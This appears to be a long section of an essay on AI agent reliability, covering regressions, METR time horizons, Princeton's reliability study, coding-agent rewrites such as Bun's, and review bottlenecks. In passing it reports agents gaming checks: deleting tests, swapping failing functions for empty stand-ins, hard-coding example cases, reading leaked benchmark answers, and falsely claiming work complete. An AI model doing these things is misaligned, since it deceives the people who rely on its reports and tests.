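Claude Opus 4.8 got worse at creative writing. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) mentions a "brief, much complained-about regression" in ratings from people who compare models' writing side by side, but presents it as an exception because the best models' ratings rose steadily over the longer period. The episode shows that a newer version can do a task worse, but it doesn't suggest a lasting decline in AI writing. Researchers have also found that some newer models are more likely than older ones to overstate scientific findings in summaries. Readers are less likely to notice this than a decline in the quality of a story.

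People can easily mistake a change in a model's behaviour for a loss of ability, as an early and widely reported case shows. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). The model's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%.

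The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% without doing any mathematics, and the June version had mostly switched to answering "not prime". The June version had also put formatting marks around its code, and the study counted such programs as failures without checking whether the code inside was correct. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that weren't prime and found that accuracy still fell, from 84% for the earlier version to 51% for the June version. They attributed this partly to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to.

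OpenAI has long since replaced both versions, so the figures don't apply to current agents. But the formatting marks still illustrate a practical problem. If a company's software ran GPT-4's code automatically, the marks in the June version's output would have broken that software even if the code was just as good.

### The comparison with search engines

A product can also get worse slowly because of how people respond to it, as Prospect illustrates with web search. The essay mostly blames outsiders rather than the search companies. Google's and Bing's algorithms improved, but once so many people depended on search, merchants and marketers had good reason to manipulate the results. When search engines began to favour Reddit posts as more authentic, marketers posted their links on Reddit.

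Agents that read web pages face the same problem, and search specialists already sell courses on influencing AI systems. Keeping an old model would not prevent this, because it would read the same manipulated pages as a new one.

A model's owners can have their own reasons to make it worse. When a user asked Elon Musk's chatbot Grok about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, it named misinformation and disinformation. The next day its answer was low fertility rates, which matched Musk's view.

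Customers can put pressure on companies by leaving for a competitor or running a model with published weights. Several users cancelled their Claude Code subscriptions in spring 2026, and Anthropic reversed two of its three changes after complaints or further tests and repaired the third. But competition works best against faults that customers notice and dislike. Users who tried OpenAI's flattering update before its release liked it, and outsiders learned of Fable 5's hidden limits from Anthropic's own document. Competition also doesn't clean up the web. Google had a spam problem even though Bing existed, and marketers can still write pages for Kimi K3 to read when people run it on their own servers to prevent Moonshot from changing it.

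Manipulation matters more for some tasks than others. An agent that repairs code against good tests has some protection, because a marketer can't easily make a failing test pass, but an agent that picks a supplier from online reviews has much less. If manipulation outpaces progress in agents, it will probably do so first in broader tasks that depend on other people's claims. The rising time horizons that METR reports can't rule this out, because few of METR's tasks depend on such claims.

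### Why being the weakest doesn't settle whether an agent is good enough

Even if no version ever got worse at anything, the saying would only mean that later agents will be better than today's, not that they will be good enough for a given job. Suppose an agent processes 80% of a company's invoices correctly, and its next versions manage 84%, 86% and 87%. If each gain continues to be half the size of the last, every version will be better than the one before, but none will reach 88%. A company that needs 75% could already use today's agent, while one that needs 99% would never get a version that is good enough.

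An agent can get worse and still be good enough to use. A company that needs an 80% success rate could use the 87% version, and could keep using it if an update took it back to 84%. But the company can't tell from either average whether the agent will process the same kind of invoice correctly every time, and this consistency has risen more slowly than average success.

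## Why a capable agent can still be unreliable

Two agents can each succeed on 90% of their runs but fail in different ways. An erratic agent can do every task but fails at random on one run in ten. A steady agent always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. An ordinary benchmark gives them the same score, but a company would have to use them differently.

Suppose the company runs each task eight times. The chance that the erratic agent succeeds all eight times is 0.9^8, or 43%. The chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.1^8, which is practically 100%. For the steady agent, both figures are 90%, because it gets the same result each time it repeats a task. Researchers call the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k. With one attempt, both equal the average success rate.

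Once the company has worked out which tasks the steady agent fails, it can give those to people and leave the rest to the agent. The erratic agent could fail on any task, so someone has to check all its work. But if a program can do the checking, the erratic agent is better, because the company can run it again after a failure, and two attempts are enough 99% of the time. Random failures therefore matter much less when a program can check the work, as in repairing code against good tests, than when a person has to judge each result.

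Where real agents fall between these extremes depends on the work. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, a sceptical essay from mid-2026, lists several benchmarks that report both the average and pass^k. On TaxBench, which uses real questions from tax clients, GPT-5.5 Pro averaged about 78% and had a pass^5 of about 29%. That is almost exactly 0.78^5, the figure for an agent that fails purely at random. On τ-bench Banking, a customer-support test with almost 700 documents to consult, GPT-5.5 averaged about 37% and had a pass^4 of about 21%, whereas purely random failure would have given 2%. More than half of its successes came from tasks it completed every time.

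### How small risks add up

A long task has more places to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it has a 36% chance of getting through 20 steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this idea into a simple model of METR's results. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Success then declines with length in the way a radioactive substance decays, and METR's 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life:

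P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work in a row.

The formula also gives the longest task an agent can do at any success rate p: h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra, the longest task is 13 hours at 80% and 35 minutes at 99%. Raising the 99% horizon to 40 hours would take about six doublings, or a little under two years at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling and about three and a half years at the old pace of seven months.

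The simplest explanation for such a pattern would be that a task consists of many small steps, that the agent's failures on them are independent, and that any one failure ruins the whole task. Real agents can do better or worse than these assumptions imply. An agent that runs tests can find and repair its own mistakes. If it repaired four out of five in the example above, its effective success rate per step would rise from 95% to 99%, and its chance of completing all 20 steps from 36% to 82%. But later steps can be harder because the agent has more material to keep track of. Arachne cites LOCA-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 96% of tasks with 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of material and on under 15% with 256,000.

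Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon will be about a third of the 50% horizon, but the fraction is smaller in METR's measurements. The figures below for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are the ones Ord used. Those for GPT-5 come from METR's report, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

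| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 3.9 hours | just over 1 hour |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon only four- or fivefold. Part of this gap probably comes from the way METR fits its curve, so it is weaker evidence that reliability is falling behind than it appears. METR's method assumes that a capable model almost never fails a very short task. Models occasionally do, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR's analyst counted every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon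 rose to over 2 hours.

The analyst also tested which curves best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The best curves had the same slope for every model, which implies that the 80% horizon grows exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had found nearly identical doubling times, 213 days for the 80% horizon and 212 days for the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon, but there is no firm evidence that it is growing more slowly.

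### Whether the risk stays constant

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the risk change as a task goes on:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

This is Ord's model when k is 1, but the risk per minute falls with time if k is lower. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), where he took a k of 0.6 as typical of AI agents.

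A falling risk sounds like good news, and for tasks longer than the 50% horizon it is. But for a given 50% horizon, it also means that more of the failures come early, so success on short tasks is worse than Ord first calculated. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the two versions give these lengths:

| Success rate | Constant risk (k = 1) | Falling risk (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
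| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

If k stays at 0.6, raising the 99% horizon to 40 hours would take about ten doublings (three years at the recent pace) instead of six. k has changed little as models improved, and Hamilton found no link between k and model size.

METR's results don't establish that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works, because they record whether the agent completed tasks of different lengths, not when it went wrong. Ord pointed out in 2025 that if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, averaging them makes the risk appear to fall over time even if it is constant within each task. The lower k for people might have a similar explanation, because their curve combines people of different ability. The lower k might also mean that people are better at correcting their mistakes, as Hamilton suggests.

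The 99% figures are the least certain. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter. Hamilton estimates that researchers would need more than 10,000 tasks to tell such curves apart at very low failure rates. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at high success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%.

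### How Princeton measured reliability

All these horizons are still based on average success. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers also ask how a system fails, and a team at Princeton University applied their approach to AI agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divided reliability into four dimensions and measured them with twelve scores, each from 0 to 1:

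- Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. The researchers ran each task five times. If a share p of the runs succeeded, the task scored (2p − 1)², which is 1 when all the runs agree and 0 for an even split. In the long run, the steady agent from the opening example would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64. Three further scores compare the kinds of action the agent took, their order, and the time and money it used.
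- Robustness is whether an agent copes with small disturbances. The researchers made tools fail 20% of the time, changed details such as date formats, and reworded the instructions without altering their meaning. Each score is the agent's accuracy under the disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1.
- Predictability is whether the agent's confidence helps a user anticipate failure. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. One score measures calibration, which is how closely the ratings match the actual success rate, and another measures discrimination, which is how well they separate successes from failures. The third, the Brier score, combines both by averaging the squared gap between the confidence and the result.
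- Safety is how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. A language model read the record of each run and looked for violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or cancelling a booking without the customer's consent.

The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety separate because an average could hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%.

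The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

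### What the agents scored

On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, and the most accurate agent scores 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

The narrow range of reliability scores makes the gap between gains in accuracy and gains in reliability look larger than it is. An agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent, and even the weakest agent scored 0.80 for getting the same outcome on repeated runs. Reliability therefore started high and had less room to rise. If we instead measure how far each agent falls short of a perfect score, the most accurate agent's shortfall was about a quarter of the weakest agent's in accuracy and about half in reliability. Reliability still lags on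 this measure, but by less.

The most accurate agent scored 0.85 for consistent outcomes. With five runs per task, that means it succeeded on some runs and failed on others for between a sixth and a quarter of the tasks. Agents also commonly chose similar kinds of action each time but took them in a different order. That matters to anyone who has to audit the work or undo part of it.

Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that differences in how structured the tasks are explain much of this gap. An airline agent on τ-bench has a limited set of valid actions, so a slight misreading of a request can do only limited damage. On GAIA, the same misreading can start a different web search, and later steps build on the error. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, including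 difficulty, so comparing the two can't confirm this explanation. If it is right, agents will become dependable in structured work well before they do in open-ended work, even if their average scores rise equally fast in both.

Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but reworded instructions caused more trouble. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the agent with the highest overall reliability lost almost a quarter of its accuracy when the researchers reworded its instructions. An agent could be tested thoroughly on a company's own wording and still give worse results when customers describe the same problem differently.

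Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often as consistent or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a problem. The scoring may also explain some of the difference, since a small model that can't do a task will fail it consistently. Models that reason at length before acting were mostly more reliable than those that don't, but reasoning improved their accuracy more than their reliability.

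The researchers also had to correct their own work. The first version's formula for consistent outcomes gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five attempts scored the same as three. That version reported scores of 0.30 to 0.75, while the corrected averages range from 0.55 to 0.87. The team also discovered that agents could find the GAIA answers in a file left in their working folder or in copies of the test online. It blocked both sources, and the general pattern held.

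The study ran each benchmark with a single harness, and neither harness was Claude Code or Codex. It therefore measures models in a standard research set-up, and a better harness might make the same models more reliable. The study also has no results for the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

### Whether an agent's confidence helps

The steady agent is only safe to use if someone can tell which tasks it will fail. Its own confidence could provide that warning, but good calibration isn't enough. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence after every task is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help identify the failures. Another agent might report 95% after each success and 85% after each failure. It is overconfident, but its discrimination is perfect, so a company could accept every result above 90% and check the rest.

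Calibration has improved markedly in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but discrimination on GAIA has stagnated and, in some of the newest models, declined. The most accurate agent on GAIA answered 79% of the questions correctly but scored only 0.57 for discrimination. This means that it gave a randomly chosen success a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure 57% of the time, hardly better than chance. Its Brier score was 0.80, worse than the 0.84 it would have scored by reporting 79% confidence on every question.

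On τ-bench, discrimination has improved but remains weak. For most models, accepting only the results they were most confident in was no better than accepting results at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. All the agents were badly overconfident, although newer Claude models had improved a little. A company that trusted the confidence ratings of most of these agents would get far more errors than it expected, and it would have to check nearly all the results to find them.

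A more recent test, AA-Omniscience, measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives models factual questions that they may decline to answer. It then takes the questions a model didn't get right and calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) put this share at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

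A low share isn't enough to make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. And the test covers factual recall, not long tasks with tools. But GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models on Epoch's index and still guesses more often than not, so high capability doesn't prevent guessing. The Gemini figures show that guessing can be avoided.

Agents have a similar problem with incomplete instructions. Arachne describes Human-in-Loop-Bench, which removes information from programming and database tasks or makes the request ambiguous, and lets the agent ask a simulated user for what is missing. With complete information, models succeeded at least once in three attempts on 75% to 89% of tasks. With incomplete or ambiguous requests, that fell to between 4% and 24%, and by mid-2026 the best result was still only about 29%. The agents could do most of the tasks but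 often failed to get the details they needed from the user. Agents can also report flawed work as finished.

### Whether reliability will catch up

Arachne argues that reliability improves more slowly than capability in general. Part of its evidence is that scores on τ-bench Banking and a test of factual accuracy have risen less than scores on a broad index. These scores are weaker evidence than the Princeton study because they are averages, and a slow rise may only mean that the tests are hard. An agent that completes 37% of banking tasks can't yet do most of them, however consistent it is.

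In *New Paper*, an essay about the study's first version, the Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider how their conclusion might be wrong and admit that their choice of measures is partly subjective. They chose the measures before running the experiments, which kept them from picking ones on which progress looked slow. But progress still looks smaller because the starting point was high.

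They also admit that reliability could lag behind accuracy and still improve quickly. If the overall score kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% in about three years, but they don't expect that because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Even on that assumption, steady growth in time horizons would make agents much more reliable at any job of fixed length. Under Ord's original model, an agent with a 40-hour horizon completes a one-hour job 98.3% of the time, and one with a 400-hour horizon completes it 99.8% of the time. At the recent pace, horizons grow that much in a year. With Hamilton's falling risk, success rises from 93% to 98% over the same year, and cutting failures tenfold takes about 20 months.

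As agents become more capable, they therefore become more reliable at tasks they can already do fairly well, but they remain unreliable at their longest tasks. A user who keeps giving an agent the same hour-long job should see it fail less and less, while one who gives it a longer job with every release may see no improvement. This could be why some users find agents far more dependable than before and others still have to check everything.

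The calculation assumes that failure rates on short tasks will keep falling along with the rest, which may not happen. METR's data include occasional failures on tasks that should be very easy, and a small risk of failure on every task, regardless of length, would cap the success rate. METR's analyst tried a cap of 99.5% because of research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of their attempts at trivial tasks. Rabanser and colleagues accept that unpredictable failures would stop mattering at some level of accuracy, which they put between 99.9% and 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level, though many jobs require much less accuracy.

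The best reason to expect faster progress is that some parts of reliability have already improved. Recent models are better calibrated and break fewer rules. Rabanser and colleagues take this as a sign that developers trained for these qualities, but they can't confirm it because the companies keep their training methods secret. Results on AA-Omniscience also support this interpretation, since leading models differ far more in how often they guess than a gap in general ability would suggest.

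The improvement in safety is incomplete. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation on τ-bench, and according to Arachne, GPT-5.5 still committed violations of medium or high severity on 6% of tasks and Opus 4.7 on 12%. Consistency and discrimination have improved least, either because developers haven't yet concentrated on them or because they are harder to train. Developers can measure consistency by running the same task repeatedly, but to train discrimination they also need to know which results were right. For code with good tests, a program can check this. Training discrimination takes the most work for open-ended tasks, where someone has to judge the results first and where users most need warnings about possible errors.

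## What coding agents can be relied on to do

Programmers have spent decades building tools that find mistakes in software, and a coding agent can use all of them. How much a user can trust the agent's work depends on how much those tools check.

### How a coding agent checks its own work

After an edit, a coding agent can run a compiler as well as the tests. A compiler translates code into instructions a computer can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. The error messages often give the file and line at fault, so the agent can start its next edit there.

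Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a function that identifies leap years, and supplies two tests: 2024 is a leap year and 2023 isn't. The agent's first version misspells a name, so the compiler rejects it. The second swaps the two answers, so both tests fail. The third treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It compiles and passes both tests, but it is wrong about 2100, which is divisible by four but won't be a leap year. The compiler misses this mistake because it breaks no rule of the language, and the tests miss it because neither covers 2100.

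Passing tests shows only that the program gave the expected results for the tested inputs on the machine that ran the tests. An agent can also pass by weakening the tests, as the Second Thoughts essayist's agent did when it decided to remove seven of them. Tests are therefore better evidence when there are many of them, someone other than the agent wrote them, and the agent can't change them. *SWE-bench Science* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks in scientific software, scores each repair on public tests and on private ones kept outside the agent's workspace.

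### Repairing bugs

Agents have improved most visibly at repairing bugs that someone has already reported. The SWE-bench benchmark gives an agent a real bug report and the code of a public Python project, and tests check the repair. When researchers introduced it in October 2023, the best model solved about 2% of the tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top two entries on the leaderboard for its 500-task Verified version each solved 396 tasks, or 79%. The paper found no statistically significant difference between any neighbouring entries in the top thirty, so the benchmark can no longer rank the best agents. The leading agents also solve mostly the same tasks, so giving a failed repair to another of them will often not help.

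Agents do worse when they have to find the bug themselves. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) gave 15 agents up to eight hours per task to find bugs in interactive software. The best passed 59% of the tasks, and nine of the 15 passed fewer than half. Nearly all the failures came from missing the bug. Existing features still worked in at least 97.5% of tasks, so an agent that failed usually left the program no worse.

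A repair that passes its tests may still not be one that the program's maintainers want. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which others can review before it is merged into the main version. In May 2025, Microsoft began an experiment with GitHub's Copilot agent on dotnet/runtime, a project with millions of lines of code at the core of its .NET platform. By March 2026, the maintainers had merged 67.9% of the agent's pull requests on which they had reached a decision, compared with 87.1% of those from Microsoft staff. A maintainer had requested each of the agent's changes, so the 67.9% covers only work that people chose for it.

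### Two large rewrites

Programmers long considered it a mistake to rewrite a working program from scratch, because doing so took a lot of work and usually gave customers little that was new. Agents have made rewrites much less work. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists rewrites that Shopify, X, Discord and other companies completed or announced within a few months. The rewrites of Bun and GitHub's Copilot runtime are among the best documented.

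Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code is built on it. Jarred Sumner wrote Bun in Zig, a language that requires programmers to manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes. In May 2026, Sumner tried using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate the whole program into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail, but Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model and bought Bun in December 2025.

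Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files. Agents then translated all 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and another corrected them. At first none of the new code worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which 64 agents worked through in parallel. Once the program could run, the agents moved on to failing tests. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and 11 days after the start, every test passed on all six platforms.

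During those days, Sumner mostly watched the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Some agents ran commands that interfered with other agents' unsaved work. When Sumner told agents to get everything to compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins that did nothing. Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running. On one version of Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests that made almost 1.4 million comparisons, and the agents hadn't deleted or skipped any of the tests.

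The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of release versions, so a feature that worked during development sometimes broke for users. In another, an agent left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests missed this because none of them exceeded the lower limit, though some real projects did.

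The new version had those 19 faults, but it also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6. Sumner reports that Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June 17 and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison found an unreleased version of Bun inside an installed copy of Claude Code, which supports the first claim.

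GitHub rewrote its Copilot runtime, the harness behind its coding agent, more gradually. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), its engineers replaced the old TypeScript code with Rust piece by piece and kept releasing new versions throughout. GitHub's publicity credited one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub led the work, but teammates built the connections to other software and reviewed the work, although no person read all the new code.

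| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| New Rust code | about 780,000 lines | more than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI use | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Method | all at once | 128 pull requests |
| Engineers' estimate without agents | three engineers for a year | a whole team for a year or two |

The estimates in the last row come from Sumner and Toub, whom Downie (2026) quotes in *Making the migration affordable*. Nobody can check them, because neither company would have done the work by hand just to compare.

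Both rewrites suited agents because a working program already showed how the new version should behave, so nobody had to decide that. It also helped that Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. Agents have also rewritten Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Chacon reports in *Grit* that the result passes the original's entire test suite.

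A translation also divides easily into small pieces, so by METR's definition much of the Bun rewrite would count as thousands of short tasks. People are less likely to publish a detailed account of a failed rewrite, so these cases show what agents can do with extensive tests and an expert in charge, but not how often such projects succeed.

### Building new software from a description

A new program has no earlier version to check it against, and its user may be able to supply only a few examples. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents under those conditions by asking them to build complete AI agents, such as ones that translate scientific PDFs or analyse a database. Each coding agent received written requirements and two example cases, and could see its score on the examples as it worked. The researchers then tested each finished agent on six unseen cases, some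 of which covered written requirements that the examples left out.

Eleven of the 50 attempts to build a product from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases. On the unseen cases, those eleven averaged 9.9, slightly below the 11.2 average for all 50. A high score on the examples therefore did not indicate that the product would work. One of the eleven had the two example cases written directly into its code.

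Reading the code would hardly have helped either. The researchers had a language model grade the code's quality without running it. With the weakest coding agent excluded, products that scored zero on the unseen cases got an average grade of 44.2, and the rest got 45.8. But when the researchers ran the products, 58% of the runs failed a basic check, nearly all because the program crashed or ran out of time.

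The coding agents' final reports were more informative, but only when they admitted a partial failure. The records contradicted 6 of the 42 reports on these products, and all 6 had claimed that the work was complete. A user can therefore trust an agent's admission of failure more than its claim of success.

The researchers tried some remedies on two of the tasks, PDF translation and slide-making. Telling a coding agent to write extra test cases and run its product from start to finish raised the average translation score from 39 to 49, a gain within the normal variation between attempts, and barely changed the slide-making score. An agent that misunderstands a requirement may well build the same misunderstanding into its tests. Increasing the number of examples from zero to two helped a great deal, but increasing it from two to four did not.

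These tasks are harder than most programming because the product is an agent, built around a model that can respond differently each time. A language model also did the grading, and the researchers didn't test any GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, which may do better. Part of the contrast with Bun is unrelated to the model, because Sumner's agents had more than 60,000 tests to satisfy and these agents had two examples.

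### Whether developers get more done

A 2025 trial by METR found that the AI tools available early that year slowed experienced developers down. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% less, although both results were also consistent with no effect. The follow-up probably underestimated the benefit because many participants had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

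Company records show a larger gain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

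To find out how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as a control. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept growing with use, to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell from the data whether better AI caused it. They therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09. Two other statistical methods gave smaller and less certain estimates.

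The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This may help explain why METR's first trial, which used mature projects, found a slowdown.

### The shortage of reviewers

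The company's pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Human checking had become the bottleneck, as one would expect from Catalini's argument.

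The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence that the code is good, because someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and people were examining less of the code. He and colleagues also had no data on outages or on how hard the new code will be to change. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else.

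Studies disagree on whether AI tools make code harder to maintain. He et al. cite several in which the tools led to more complex code or more technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no extra trouble extending code that others had written with AI. The Bun rewrite avoided part of the problem because the Rust code closely follows the Zig code that the team already understood. A team lacks that understanding when agents write a new program and nobody reads the code closely.

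### What to delegate and how to supervise it

Agents are most reliable when they have to preserve behaviour that extensive tests cover, as in translating a program or reorganising its code. An expert can then supervise the work without reading every line, provided that the agents can't weaken the tests and the team can return to the old version. Bun's 19 regressions suggest that a large rewrite will still introduce some faults. That may be acceptable for a developer tool, but software that controls medical equipment would need much stronger checks.

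Fixing a reported bug is also a good job for an agent if a test can reproduce it. Someone who knows the project should still review the change, since the maintainers of dotnet/runtime rejected many changes that they had asked agents to make. For a new feature, a person has to specify what it should do and keep some test cases hidden from the agent. Agents can't yet be left to build a whole product from a short description, because the user may have no way to tell a working product from one that works only on the examples.

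### Why more code hasn't brought as much finished software

Merging a change is only one step towards software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Commits, the individual changes that a developer saves to a project, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. But according to MIT Sloan, this increase of up to 180% led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

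Both figures can be true because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose it accounts for 36% of that work, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, a 180% increase. The whole job then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77%, of the time it used to, which allows 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, releases could rise by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and prepare it for users.

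The economists similarly attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, and they estimate that AI effort substitutes poorly for human effort in producing software (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. Some of the new apps may serve a few people very well, and others may have taken users from existing apps. Agents that only write code faster will do little to close the gap, but agents that people could trust to review and test code would remove part of the bottleneck.

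## What security-testing agents can be relied on to do

Security testing means searching software or a network for flaws with the owner's permission. Testers mainly look for vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could use to read, change or disable something without permission. Most bugs, such as a button in the wrong place, aren't vulnerabilities because an attacker can't use them this way.

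### Why the work suits agents

A tester can often prove that a flaw exists by demonstrating it. If an agent reports that a certain file makes a program crash, anyone can open the file in that program to check. The result is valid even if the agent tried many wrong ideas first.

Failed attempts also cost little. If an agent has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw in one attempt, and each attempt costs $20, then 50 independent attempts would cost $1,000 and have a 92% chance of finding the flaw at least once. The real chance would be lower, because agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. Even so, pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) matters more here than pass^k (success in all k attempts), unlike in invoice processing, where an agent that was right 5% of the time would be useless.

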